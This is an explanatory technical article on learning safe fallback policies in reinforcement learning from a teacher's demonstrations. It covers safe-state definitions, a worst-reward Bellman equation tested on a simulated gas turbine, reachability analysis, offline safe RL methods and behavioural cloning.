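# Learning a Safe Fallback Policy from a Teacher's Demonstration

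## What a fallback policy is and why a teacher demonstrates it

A fallback policy is a controller that takes over when a learning system gets into a dangerous situation, protects the machine from damage and returns it to familiar conditions. Much of the literature calls it a "backup policy". The idea comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to control something by trying actions and observing the results. On a gas turbine or a helicopter, unlike in a video game, a single bad trial can wreck the machine, so engineers pair the program that experiments with a second controller that can bring the machine back to safety. If no such controller already exists, they can train one on a recording of a teacher, human or automatic, who ran the machine without breaking it.

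Abbeel and Ng (2005), in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning*, describe the first crash of their autonomous-helicopter project. A human pilot, not a learning program, was exploring the limits of the aircraft by moving the control sticks through their extreme ranges, and the strain made the rotor head disintegrate in mid-air. They worry about algorithms that explore this way by design. E3, the best-known one at the time, drives a system towards whichever states it models worst. On a helicopter those include states that end in a crash, and in a chemical plant they may include an explosion. The common ε-greedy rule, a cruder method, picks a random action some small fraction of the time, regardless of what the action might do. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) adds that exploration that follows a consistent but bad plan could be worse than random actions.

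Plant operators want a controller that learns from data, even though they could avoid all this by not exploring. Hans (2014) gives two reasons in *Advancing the Applicability of Reinforcement Learning to Autonomous Control*: often nobody has an adequate mathematical description of the plant, and the plant changes as it wears.

### States, actions and policies

The *state* is what the controller can measure at a given moment, such as a turbine's pressure, temperature and power. An *action* changes a setting, such as a valve position. After each action, the system moves to a new state and the controller receives a *reward*, a single number that scores the step. Each step is called a *transition* and is written (s, a, r, s′) for state, action, reward and next state. A *trajectory* is a recorded sequence of steps. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, for each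 state.

A *Markov decision process* (MDP) consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) and a reward function R. It assumes that the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current state and action. Reinforcement learning usually looks for the policy with the highest expected return. The return is the sum r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less.

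Hans uses chess to show that the consequences of an action can come long after it. Only the last move earns a reward, although every earlier move shaped the final position. Damage to a machine often works like this too. The action that makes the damage unavoidable may come many steps before the machine breaks, and a controller that uses only the current reward will not detect the problem in between.

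### Fatal, supercritical, critical, safe

*Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues, 2008) gives definitions that account for this delay, all based on a single safety threshold τ for the reward.

A car sliding towards a wall in an icy car park illustrates the whole set. Its state is its distance from the wall in metres and its speed in metres per second. Each second, the driver increases the speed by 1 m/s, holds it or reduces it by 1 m/s, and the car then travels at the new speed for one second. It crashes if it would travel further than the distance left. Stopping with the bumper just touching the wall does no damage.

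A transition is *fatal* if its reward is less than τ. In the car park, the fatal transition is the second in which the car hits the wall. An action is fatal in a state if it leads to a fatal transition with positive probability.

A state is *supercritical* if no policy starting from it can guarantee that a fatal transition never occurs. For example, a car at 4 m/s that brakes as hard as it can covers 3, then 2, then 1 metre, so it needs 6 metres to stop. With only 5 metres left, the car is undamaged but certain to crash, so its state is supercritical. An action is supercritical if it leads to a supercritical state with positive probability.

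A state is *critical* if it is not supercritical but at least one action in it is supercritical or fatal. For example, at 4 m/s with 12 metres left, the driver can still stop, but if he speeds up, he will have 7 metres left at 5 m/s and need 10 to stop. An action is critical if it is neither fatal nor supercritical but leads to a critical state with positive probability.

A state is *safe* if it is neither critical nor supercritical: no single action, however foolish, can doom the car from there. An action is safe if it is neither fatal, supercritical nor critical. Here is how the labels fall for a car at 4 m/s, in whole metres:

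| Distance | State | Adding speed | Holding speed | Braking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| under 6 | supercritical | fatal or supercritical | fatal or supercritical | fatal or supercritical |
| 6–9 | critical | supercritical | supercritical | critical |
| 10–14 | critical | supercritical | critical | critical up to 12, safe from 13 |
| 15–18 | safe | critical | critical | safe |
| 19–25 | safe | critical | safe | safe |
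| 26 or more | safe | safe | safe | safe |

Note that a safe state can contain critical actions. It leaves room for one mistake, and perhaps not for two.

Hans and colleagues call a policy *safe* if it takes only safe actions in safe states and, from every critical state, reaches a safe state after a finite number of non-fatal transitions.

They then require two things before anyone can explore a system safely: safe policies must exist for the MDP, and exploration must start in a safe state. The first requirement can fail even when a crash is avoidable. The car with exactly 6 metres left at 4 m/s can brake, stop with its bumper against the wall and stay there undamaged forever, so its state is not supercritical. But touching the accelerator would be fatal, so the state is critical, and without a reverse gear the car can never reach a safe one. No safe policy therefore exists for that car,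 though one would if it had a reverse gear. The second requirement is needed because the learner's first guess in a critical state could make a fatal outcome unavoidable.

The words "with positive probability" also make the definition hard to apply to noisy systems. If gusts of any strength can occur, however rarely, every state of a flying helicopter carries some tiny chance of a crash, so on a strict reading every state is supercritical. Hans and colleagues did not face this difficulty because they tested their method on a deterministic turbine simulation. Work on noisy systems generally aims for a chosen level of safety instead. In the grid-world experiments of *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (2012), an agent with the safety parameter δ set to 1.0 avoids a move that it makes at a lower setting, even though the bonus for exploring there is high. In *Safe Exploration via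 Policy Priors*, Wendl, As and colleagues (2026) assume Gaussian noise and prove, under further assumptions about the system, that expected accumulated cost stays within a budget with high probability.

### Learner, safety function and fallback

These labels describe the world, and a learner cannot read them from its sensors. It can check whether a state is a *known state*, one close enough to recorded data for the learned policy to have an action for it. A known state may still be unsafe, but the learner cannot check safety, so much of the engineering consists of using the check for known states to keep the system safe.

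Hans and colleagues pair an exploring learner with two protective components, a *safety function* and a fallback policy. When the learner proposes an untried action, the safety function first estimates whether it would lead to a fatal transition, either immediately or later. If the estimated risk is low enough, the learner takes the action. If the system enters an unknown state, the fallback policy chooses the actions until the system returns to a known one. A related patent application, *Method for the Computer-Assisted Exploration of States of a Technical System* (Hans, Schneegass and colleagues, 2010), includes a variant in which the fallback policy also takes over when the safety function classes the proposed action as impermissible.

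A learner needs both a safety function and a fallback policy. Without a fallback policy, it has no data for choosing its next action once it steps into an unexplored state. It also needs the safety function because it might otherwise invoke the fallback too late, in a supercritical state where no controller can guarantee a rescue.

The two also depend on each other, because the safety function estimates what would happen if the fallback took over straight after the action. So an action is permissible only relative to a particular fallback. Suppose the fallback driver in the car park hesitates for one second before braking. From 4 m/s he needs 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 metres where a perfect driver needs 6. A correct safety function must then keep the learner out of every state between 6 and 10 metres at that speed, all of which a better driver could have rescued. A clumsy fallback therefore costs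 knowledge even if it prevents every accident. (The gas-turbine experiment showed this effect: exploration with the learned fallback stayed safe but covered less ground.)

Newer systems keep roughly the same split. In Wendl and colleagues' method, the learner explores optimistically, a deliberately pessimistic cost estimate guards against unsafe actions, and a conservative policy from offline data or a simulator serves as the fallback. They also train the learner in a model of the environment where an episode ends whenever the fallback would have taken over. This encourages the learner to find behaviour that gets more reward than the fallback without triggering it. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes training a safety policy first, then holding it fixed while a second policy explores under its protection.

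### Pre-specified and learned fallbacks

A *pre-specified* fallback is one that someone wrote or installed beforehand. It can be very simple. In *The Actor-Advisor* (Plisnier, Steckelmacher and colleagues, 2019), a robot learns to move around on a table, and when it gets too close to the edge, the fallback makes it turn until it no longer faces the edge. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* gives the example of a helicopter with a hard-coded sequence that spins the propellers to gain altitude near the ground. Industrial plants often have a basic controller that was installed before machine learning was considered, and Hans and colleagues would use it as the fallback if it acts safely.

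Hand-written rules work well when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know all of them. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* expresses doubt that anyone could list every possible failure of a power grid or a search-and-rescue operation in advance. Some plants also have no controller that one would trust as a fallback.

The alternative is a *learned* fallback, which an algorithm derives from recorded transitions. Hans and colleagues tried one of each kind in separate experiments. Their pre-specified fallback was a fixed rule representing an existing controller that was safe but suboptimal. Their learned fallback came from a single teacher trajectory of 324 transitions and stayed unchanged while the learner explored. Engineers can work out what a fixed rule does in any state, including states the plant has never visited, but a learned fallback is supported by evidence only in and around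 the recorded states.

### Why a teacher

The recording should come from a teacher rather than from trial and error. García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a randomly exploring system must visit an undesirable state before it can label that state undesirable. It would have to break the turbine to learn what breaks it, before it had the fallback meant to prevent this. Random exploration is also inefficient, since in a large state space it may never reach the regions that matter. A teacher avoids both problems by operating the machine in a way already known to be tolerable. The algorithm then learns offline from the recording, so its mistakes while learning can't damage the machine.

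Hans and colleagues say that the teacher in apprenticeship learning must act safely and should preferably be close to optimal. Being close to optimal matters much less for a fallback policy. García and Fernández assume a teacher who gives safe demonstrations and can guide the system back to a known situation, but whose performance is far from optimal. This standard seems right, because a fallback only has to rescue the machine and the learner can work on efficiency. The teachers in their experiments are automatic controllers. A human is not necessarily a good teacher, since the pilot who broke the helicopter would have been a poor one that day.

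Unlike in the gas-turbine study, the teacher in their setting remains available, and their algorithm queries the teacher whenever the system enters an unknown state. They do not collect demonstrations for every state beforehand because there are far too many states and most would be of no use. With a finished recording, the teacher can no longer be consulted, so the learned fallback has to produce an action in states that the teacher never showed.

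Demonstrations can also be used merely to give the learner a head start, but this is a weaker safeguard. García and Fernández (2015) argue in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that initial knowledge alone does not prevent later accidents, because continued exploration leads the learner to new states for which it has no information.

As a middle course, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* suggested training a baseline policy on a small set of demonstrations and limiting how far later exploration may depart from it. The same paper lists a separate idea, which is much closer to a fallback: use a trusted policy and a model of the environment to restrict exploration to actions from which the trusted policy could recover. For example, an aircraft may dive towards the ground if it can pull out in time. In the car park, adding 1 m/s is the same small departure from a cautious baseline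 at 30 metres and at 12, but it is harmless at 30 metres and makes the crash certain at 12. Testing whether the trusted policy could recover distinguishes these cases, which a limit on the size of departures cannot do.

Apprenticeship learning means learning a task from a teacher's demonstrations. There are three ways to turn a recorded demonstration into a controller. The first, *behavioural cloning*, uses supervised learning to fit a map from states to the teacher's actions. The second, which Abbeel and Ng use, estimates from the recording how actions change the system's state, then plans a policy on that model. The third infers the teacher's aims by looking for a reward function that explains the behaviour, then finds a policy that does well under that reward.

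The learned fallback in the gas-turbine study does not fit neatly into any of these categories. Hans and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the teacher's transitions rather than copying the teacher's choices. They did not need to infer the teacher's aims because the recording included rewards as well as states and actions. A policy with the highest expected return is not necessarily safe, so they replaced the sum of rewards in the usual objective with the lowest reward still to come.

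## Learning the fallback by planning for the best worst reward

To learn a fallback policy, Hans and colleagues first recorded a teacher's transitions. For each recorded action, they calculated the lowest reward that would follow if the best available action were taken at every later step. They then built a policy that always takes the action with the highest of these values, and kept it fixed while a separate learner explored.

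### Why a reward-maximising policy may be unsafe

A sum of rewards can be high even when one step is fatal. Suppose the safety threshold is −1, and one plan gives rewards of 4, 4 and −2 while another gives 1.5 three times. The first plan totals 6 and the second 4.5, so a reward-maximising policy follows the first and damages the machine on the third step. Discounting makes this worse when the damage comes late. With γ = 0.9, a reward fifty steps away counts for about half a per cent of its size.

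The lowest reward is more useful here than an enormous penalty for damage, because it also separates actions that came close to the threshold from actions that stayed well clear of it. A good teacher never damages the machine, so the recording contains no fatal transition to penalize.

The patent by Hans and colleagues gives a second reason. Even a policy that is optimal and safe in theory can become unsafe if it generalises wrongly to a state slightly different from those in its data. A policy that keeps its worst reward high leaves a larger margin for such errors.

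### The worst-reward equation

Reinforcement learning usually stores its plans as a function Q(s, a), a score for taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. For ordinary returns, Q satisfies the *Bellman optimality equation*, in which the score of an action is the expected value of its immediate reward plus γ times the best score available in the next state. Hans and colleagues replaced the addition with a minimum:

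Q(s, a) = min over s′ of min[ R(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The term "max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)" is the best worst reward obtainable from the next state s′. The inner minimum compares it with the reward R for the step into s′ and keeps the smaller, because a run of steps is scored by its worst reward. If the same action can lead to several next states, the outer minimum takes the worst of them. There is no discount factor because it is normally used to keep an endless sum from growing without limit, and this equation doesn't sum rewards.

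If Q(s, a) is at least the safety threshold τ, some way of continuing after action a never produces a fatal transition. Otherwise, no way of continuing is guaranteed to avoid one. A state is therefore supercritical exactly when all its actions score below τ, provided that Q is the right solution and accurate.

On a noisy plant, the outer minimum is severe because the definitions count every outcome that occurs "with positive probability", however unlikely. The patent describes it more loosely, in one place as the expected value of the minimum and in another as the minimum of the expected value. All three are the same in the deterministic turbine simulation.

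### Too many solutions

Setting Q(s, a) = c everywhere solves the equation for any constant c below every possible reward, because the inner maximum is then c and the smaller of R and c is also c. For example, a table filled with −1,000 is a valid solution for a machine whose rewards never fall below −200, but it has no practical value because it gives every action the same score.

An example with a single state shows why the equation has more than one solution. Suppose the state has one action, which earns 0.66 and leads back to the same state. The equation becomes q = min(0.66, q), which holds for 0.66 and every smaller number. The worst reward that will actually occur is 0.66, the largest of these solutions. In general, too, the largest solution is the intended one.

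The patent's remedy is to start from Q = +∞ and apply the equation repeatedly. After the first pass, each action's score is its immediate reward. After the second, it is the worst reward over two steps with the best follow-up, and each later pass adds one more step. The scores can only fall, and they can never fall below any solution, because raising the scores on the right-hand side of the equation never lowers the result. With a finite recording, every score is also one of the recorded rewards, so the scores must stop changing after a finite number of passes, at the largest solution. If the scores started at −∞, they would stay there.

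### BurnSim, the simulated turbine

Hans and colleagues tested the method on BurnSim, a small simulation they wrote to imitate a problem with real gas turbines. Operators want as much power as possible, but at high power the combustion chamber develops a "humming" that can damage the turbine.

The state is a pair (f, h). Fuel f corresponds directly to power and takes twenty values from 0 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05. Humming h is any number from 0 upwards. The three actions decrease f by 0.05, keep it or increase it by 0.05, and an action that would take f out of its range leaves it unchanged. Humming then follows from the new fuel level f′:

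h′ = max(2f′h, f′/5)

and the reward for the step is

r = 4f′² − ((h′ − f′/5)/5)²

with τ = −1. The first term rewards power and the second penalises humming above the normal amount for that fuel level.

All the difficulty comes from the factor 2f′, which exceeds 1 when the fuel is above 0.50, so excess humming grows at every step. It shrinks when the fuel is below 0.50 and stays the same at exactly 0.50. Reducing the fuel from a higher level therefore doesn't reduce the humming until the fuel falls below 0.50, and the humming keeps growing on the way down.

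In an example from the patent, the controller starts at zero and increases the fuel at every step. The reward rises with each step, reaching 3.21 when the turbine is at f = 0.95 and h = 3.35. Even if the controller reduces the fuel at every step from then on, humming climbs to 59.14 and the reward falls to −138.45. The last state on this climb from which the turbine can still be saved is at f = 0.85.

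The boundary is a fine one. Take two turbines at f = 0.80, one with h = 1.95 and the other with h = 2.05. Their latest rewards are 2.43 and 2.42, which no operator would tell apart. Suppose that both reduce fuel at every step from now on:

| Fuel | Humming, first turbine | Reward | Humming, second turbine | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 1.95 | 2.43 | 2.05 | 2.42 |
| 0.75 | 2.93 | 1.94 | 3.08 | 1.91 |
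| 0.70 | 4.10 | 1.33 | 4.31 | 1.27 |
| 0.65 | 5.32 | 0.61 | 5.60 | 0.49 |
| 0.60 | 6.39 | −0.13 | 6.72 | −0.30 |
| 0.55 | 7.03 | −0.70 | 7.39 | −0.91 |
| 0.50 | 7.03 | **−0.92** | 7.39 | **−1.12** |
| 0.45 | 6.32 | −0.74 | 6.65 | −0.91 |

The first turbine survives with a worst reward of −0.92. The second crosses the threshold at f = 0.50, six steps after a reward of 2.42. No other plan could have saved it, because humming grows without limit while the fuel stays above 0.50, and any delay in lowering the fuel to 0.50 means more humming when it gets there. At f = 0.80, a turbine can be saved only if its humming is below about 1.99.

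For the first turbine, ranking the three actions by immediate reward gives the opposite order to ranking them by worst reward. Increasing fuel earns 2.49 on the next step, keeping it constant earns 2.21 and decreasing it earns 1.94. If the controller then does its best to recover, the worst rewards are −13.46, −3.97 and −0.92 respectively. Under the worst-reward equation, the best action is therefore to decrease fuel, which is the only one of the three that avoids damage.

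### Staying out of harm is only half of the job

Hans and colleagues also require a safe policy to lead from critical states back to safe ones, and they rely on the fallback to return the learner to known states. The worst-reward equation has no term for returning to safe or known states.

In BurnSim, for example, suppose the turbine has fuel f = 0.50 and humming h = 3.0. Keeping the fuel constant earns 0.66 at every step forever, because humming doesn't change at that fuel level. Decreasing the fuel would reduce the humming, but the first step would earn only 0.54. Increasing it would mean more humming on the way back. Keeping the fuel constant therefore has the best worst reward, and the humming stays at 3.0. The same happens at f = 0.50 for any humming below 5.1. The turbine is in no danger there, but if all the learner's data come from quieter operation, the fallback keeps the turbine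 in a state unfamiliar to the learner and never returns control.

The car park example from the previous section shows that the equation can also fail to lead the car out of a critical state. Suppose the car now has a reverse gear, each undamaged second earns 0 and a crash earns −10. When the car is touching the wall, it can stay there or back away. Both choices have a worst reward of 0, so a policy that maximises the worst reward may choose either. If the car stays, pressing the accelerator would still cause a crash.

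The equation does not guarantee a rapid return to known and safe states, although the patent claims that planning for the worst reward ensures one. The learned fallback evidently returned often enough in practice, since the exploration ran to its end, but that must be due to the particular turbine and recording. The paper separately advises that a fallback should head for a stationary point or area, but guaranteeing this requires making it part of the objective. Control theorists call the combined task *reach-avoid*: reach a chosen set of states, which for a fallback would be the known states, without ever crossing the limit.

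### From 324 transitions to a controller

According to the patent, the teacher's trajectory visited few enough states for Hans and colleagues to enter each one in a table and solve the worst-reward equation on that table directly. (They set the scores of actions that the teacher had not tried to −∞, so that the policy could never choose them.)

For a state outside the table, Hans and colleagues found the closest recorded state, by straight-line distance in fuel and humming, and took the best action recorded there. If humming up to 7 is divided into steps of 1/50, as it was for exploration, there are about 7,000 combinations of fuel and humming and 21,000 combinations of state and action. Some are unreachable, but 324 transitions can fill at most about 1.5 per cent of a table that size.

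The resulting policy was still sensible and moved the fuel towards 0.50 in almost all states. According to the patent, the recording had to include states with fuel above 0.50, because the algorithm could learn only from those states that reducing fuel is the safe action there. The patent also describes two regions where the policy was wrong. At fuel levels up to 0.30 with humming around 0.4, it kept the fuel constant, which did no harm because humming falls at low fuel. At fuel levels from 0.65 to 0.85 with humming of 0.1 or less, it increased the fuel, which would be undesirable in a fallback, but the turbine can never reach those states. Both errors were harmless because of facts about BurnSim that could not be learned from the recording.

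The "max over a′" step in the equation picks the best of the recorded actions, but in many parts of the state space the teacher had tried only one. In those states the algorithm copied the teacher, even where the teacher had chosen poorly.

### The two experiments

In the first experiment, Hans and colleagues used the pre-specified fallback, which increases fuel if f is at most 0.4 and decreases it otherwise. This rule doesn't get stuck at f = 0.50. Fuel ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.45, and each pair of steps multiplies the humming by 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 until the humming reaches its normal level. The learner searched a graph of the states it had visited to reach those that still had untried actions.

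The second experiment used the fallback learned from the teacher. The learner now grouped similar states into clusters and moved between clusters by solving a small reinforcement learning problem each time. In both experiments, a safety function checked actions before the learner took them, and the learner explored gradually outward from a safe starting area.

Both experiments explored large parts of the state space without a fatal transition, though the explored area was smaller with the learned fallback. The second experiment also took longer, about 98,000 steps compared with about 52,000.

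Hans and colleagues then used the collected data to train policies for normal, productive operation. These are the policies that the whole exercise was for, and they are separate from the fallback. One training method was dynamic programming with nearest-neighbour generalisation. The other was neural fitted Q-iteration, which repeatedly fits a neural network to stored transitions. The average rewards were:

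| Training method | Data from first experiment | Data from second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic programming | 1.164 | 1.132 |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration | 1.166 | 1.166 |

The best possible average is 1.166, so the weaker fallback reduced performance by at most about 3 per cent, and with the neural network there was no measurable loss. According to the patent, this is because the smaller area in BurnSim still contained every region that the optimal policy passes through. In a plant whose best operating point lies close to the limit of safety, a smaller explored area could exclude that point.

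### Why a short recording made the learner too cautious

Hans and colleagues attributed the smaller area to the short recording, which produced a fallback whose worst rewards were lower than they needed to be. The safety function therefore rejected actions "unnecessarily early". According to the patent, where the teacher had shown only one mediocre action, the fallback repeated it and so reduced humming more slowly than the pre-specified rule.

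This is the hesitant driver from the car park again, and the cost is easy to calculate for the turbine. Suppose that it is at f = 0.70. A fallback that reduces fuel at every step multiplies the humming by 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 on its way down to 0.50, or 1.716 in total. Humming at f = 0.50 must not exceed about 7.17 if the reward is to stay above −1, so this fallback can rescue the turbine from any humming up to about 4.2. Now suppose that the fallback holds the fuel for one extra step at 0.65, at 0.60 and at 0.55. Each factor above 1 then applies twice, the total becomes 2.94, and the limit drops to about 2.4. Three steps of hesitation have made every state with humming between 2.4 and 4.2 at that fuel level unsafe to enter. (This slow fallback is an illustration. Hans and colleagues don't report how long theirs hesitated.)

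The arithmetic makes their explanation believable, but comparing the experiments doesn't isolate it, because the fallback, the path-planning method and the treatment of states all changed. For the graph search, the simulation rounded humming to the nearest 1/50 at every step, which slightly altered the turbine. In the second experiment, only the learner's view of the turbine was rounded. The patent attributes the extra 46,000 steps partly to the clusters, because they break the assumption that the current state is enough to predict the next one. Hans and colleagues don't report a clean test, which would have run both fallbacks with the same path planning.

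Later work supports the general link between a weak fallback and a small safe region. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that hand-designed backup controllers often yield needlessly small safe regions, and adds a backup policy trained by reinforcement learning to enlarge them. In BurnSim, by contrast, the learned fallback did worse than the designed one. The size of the safe region depends on how quickly the fallback can get the system out of danger, not on whether the fallback was learned. The BurnSim fallback learned from one short recording, which had few examples of quick recovery.

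### The same equation in control theory

Control engineers arrived at the same calculation from another direction. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a method for computing the set of states from which a system can stay within its limits forever. It assigns each state a margin g(s), positive inside the limits and negative outside, and finds the policy whose smallest future margin is as large as possible. For a deterministic system this gives

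V(s) = min[ g(s), max over a of V(s′) ]

In BurnSim, let g(s) be the reward for arriving in s minus the threshold τ. Then V(s′) = Q(s, a) − τ, where Q(s, a) is the score from the worst-reward equation. If disturbances affect a system, the reachability calculation treats them as the choices of an imagined opponent, which corresponds to the minimum over next states in the equation of Hans and colleagues.

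Exact reachability calculations become impractical for systems with many state variables, as Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Analysis and Reinforcement Learning*, explain. Reinforcement learning copes with larger systems, but its usual convergence proofs require the update to be a *contraction*, meaning that if two different guesses for V go through the update, they come out closer together by at least a fixed factor. There can then be only one solution, and repeated updates lead to it from any starting point. The worst-reward update can't be a contraction, since it has all those constant solutions. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, had already found a discounted version of the problem with a unique solution. Fisac and colleagues introduced one suited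 to reinforcement learning:

V(s) = (1 − γ) g(s) + γ min[ g(s), max over a of V(s′) ]

The constant c from before, smaller than every margin, no longer solves the equation, because the right-hand side is now (1 − γ)g(s) + γc, which is larger than c. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey, explains that standard temporal-difference learning, which updates its estimates from one observed transition at a time, is then certain to converge to the only solution. Learning no longer has to start from +∞.

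However, discounting can make a dangerous situation look safe. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues after each step, so a danger many steps ahead counts for less. The discounted value approaches the true V only as γ approaches 1. For the second turbine in the table above, the worst reward is −1.12, which is 0.12 below the threshold, so the true value is −0.12. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is about −0.01. The sign is still right, but a tiny error in a neural network could flip it. With γ = 0.95, the value is about +0.42, so the turbine counts as safe even though it is certain to suffer damage.

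If the equation is solved exactly, the error can make a lost state look safe but not the reverse, because the discounted formula averages the worst later margin with the present one, which is never smaller. This bias is worrying in a fallback. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes a different value function that is meant to keep both the contraction and the exact meaning of the safe set.

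### Learning the safe region from fixed data

Fisac and colleagues' equation can also be solved from previously recorded data alone, as it must be when someone has a teacher's data but isn't allowed to experiment. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) do this with a method called FISOR, described in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model*. They reverse the signs, so positive numbers stand for violations and the policy minimises the largest future value.

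The main obstacle is choosing the best next action. A neural network gives a score for any action, even one that nobody tried, and a search for the best score tends to find actions whose scores are too high. FISOR therefore fits the value of each state only to the scores of recorded actions, using an error that weights them unequally. In the setting that Zheng and colleagues use, an action that looks safer than the current estimate gets weight 0.9, and one that looks more dangerous gets weight 0.1. The estimate settles close to the score of the safest recorded action. If a state has only one recorded action, as in the turbine study, the estimate settles on that action's score.

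FISOR then trains a policy with two aims. In states where violations can still be avoided, the policy seeks reward using only actions that keep them avoidable. In other states, it minimizes violations, which is very close to the job of a fallback. When Zheng and colleagues removed this second aim, accumulated violations rose above the allowed limit in five of six tasks. In one of those tasks, they went from 0.33 to 5.46 times the limit.

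The full method, FISOR, stayed within the cost limit on all 26 simulated tasks with robots and cars. None of the six methods it was compared with did so on all 26. The benchmark's limit allows a small accumulated cost, so a policy can pass with occasional safety violations.

They also tried the more usual approach of judging states by the sum of future costs. This gave lower rewards on all eight tasks, and on the simulated drone's running task the cost was 5.12 times the limit instead of 0.55 times. Their explanation is that a sum of costs has to be exactly zero in a safe state, but a learned estimate hardly ever is, so much of the safe region is judged unsafe. A worst-case value can be well below zero in a safe state, which leaves room for error.

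Two successors appeared in 2026. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) keep FISOR's worst-case estimate but change how the policy is trained on it. FISOR weights each recorded action by an exponential function of its estimated advantage, so a modest error can give a few transitions a very large influence. Their method, FOCAL, instead nudges the policy's actions toward ones with better estimates while keeping them close to the recorded ones. It also samples actions more conservatively as the estimated danger rises. They report that it met the cost limits on every task they tried.

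Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, drop the discounted value. Their method, MoViL, starts with the set of all states not currently in violation. It then removes states from which no recorded action seems to lead back into the set, and repeats this until the set stops shrinking. This closely resembles starting from Q = +∞ and looking one step further ahead on each pass. Each state has a yes-or-no label, which does not fade as the horizon grows.

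A state removed by mistake can never return to the set, and its removal may cause the states that lead to it to be removed too. MoViL uses the recording to guard against this. If a state in the data is followed by k steps without a violation, then in a deterministic system it must be survivable for k steps, so the method keeps it in the set for k rounds. A recording by a teacher who never caused damage contains many such states.

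Wang and Zhang compared the methods on a simulated car that moves at constant speed and must steer around a circular obstacle. They trained on 200,000 transitions and checked the results against an accurate numerical solution. MoViL accepted 0.42 per cent of the unsafe states and rejected 0.62 per cent of the safe ones. FISOR accepted no unsafe states but rejected 5.52 per cent of the safe ones.

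Wang and Zhang attribute FISOR's caution to its discounted values, which don't mark the boundary of the safe region exactly. That can't fully explain it, because exact discounting errs towards accepting too many states. A more likely cause is the lopsided fit, which comes close to the safest recorded action but doesn't reach it. Much of the steering in the data was random, so near the obstacle the estimate would reflect a driver somewhat worse than the best one. If so, FISOR rejected safe states for the same reason as the learner in BurnSim, which judged actions by whether a mediocre fallback could recover from them.

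In a comparison on 17 of the robot and driving tasks, MoViL stayed within the cost limit on every task. FISOR reached 1.26 times the limit on one of them, although it had stayed within the limit on every task in its original paper. MoViL did about as well when the part that estimates the safe region had only a quarter of the data, though the cloned policy and the cost estimates still had all of it.

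These data sets differ from a teacher's trajectory in size and content. Those used for FISOR contain both safe and unsafe runs, so the algorithm can learn where the limits are, but a careful teacher's recording contains no violations. Zheng and colleagues warn that a small data set could hurt their method's performance. They suggest further learning on the live system as a remedy, but that learning would itself need a fallback.

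## Copying the teacher's actions

In states where the turbine's teacher had tried only one action, the worst-reward method repeated that action. Behavioural cloning copies the teacher in every state, by fitting a rule that reproduces the teacher's action in each recorded state. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains that it does not have to model the reward, and Oh, Murooka and colleagues (2025) point out in *Self-Augmented Robot Trajectory* that imitation needs no predefined model of the environment either. Behavioural cloning is therefore convenient for a plant whose logs contain sensor readings and valve positions but no score for each step.

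If the actions are numbers, such as steering angles, training usually looks for the policy π that makes this sum over the recorded steps as small as possible:

Σ ‖π(s_t) − a_t‖²

Here a_t is the action the teacher took in state s_t. The formula doesn't depend on what happens after the action, so a steering error of two degrees counts the same on an empty road as beside a cliff. It also doesn't distinguish the teacher's good actions from the poor ones, so if the driver in the icy car park waited a second before braking, the clone will wait too. The worst-reward method could discard the delay if the recording also contained a prompt stop from the same state.

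### What cloning assumes

A machine almost never returns to exactly the state it was in during the recording, so the clone has to use the teacher's actions from similar states. García and Fernández name two assumptions behind this: nearby states have similar optimal actions, and similar actions in similar states have similar effects.

Both hold over much of the turbine's range. With the fuel at 0.80, reducing it is the right action whether the humming is 1.85 or 1.95. Steering around obstacles is harder. Suppose a car is heading for a pillar, and the teacher steers left when the car is slightly left of centre and right when it is slightly right. The teacher then takes opposite actions in two nearly identical states. A rule fitted by squared error may average these actions and drive the car straight into the pillar. A clone that looks up a single recorded action doesn't average, but it may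 still switch sides halfway if the closest recorded state changes.

Cloning also assumes that the teacher's action depends only on the current state. That was true of the automatic controllers that García and Fernández used as teachers, but a human operator also acts on memory and intention. In *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, Park and Levine (2026) simulated robot demonstrations that, like a human's, depended on more than the current state, and trained clones on an unlimited number of them. On two tasks, clones that chose one action at a time failed almost completely, while clones that committed to 25 actions at a time did much better. Researchers still disagree about why. Committing to a sequence would suit a fallback poorly, because it could not react to a gust of wind until the sequence ended.

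### The case base and the threshold

García and Fernández's algorithm is called PI-SRL (Policy Improvement through Safe Reinforcement Learning). It first clones the teacher's policy, then improves the clone by exploring around it.

The clone is a memory called a *case base*. Each case contains a state, the action taken there and an estimate of the return from that state, which plays no part in the copying. When the machine is in state s, the algorithm measures the straight-line distance d from s to every stored state s_i and finds the nearest. It then compares that distance with a threshold θ:

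s is known if min over i of d(s, s_i) ≤ θ, and unknown otherwise.

In a known state, the clone performs the action of the nearest case. The teacher takes over in unknown states because the clone has no action to perform there.

Hans and colleagues also looked up the nearest recorded state for their turbine fallback, but they used the result however far away that state was. They had little choice because a fallback, unlike a learner, has no other policy to take over in an unknown state.

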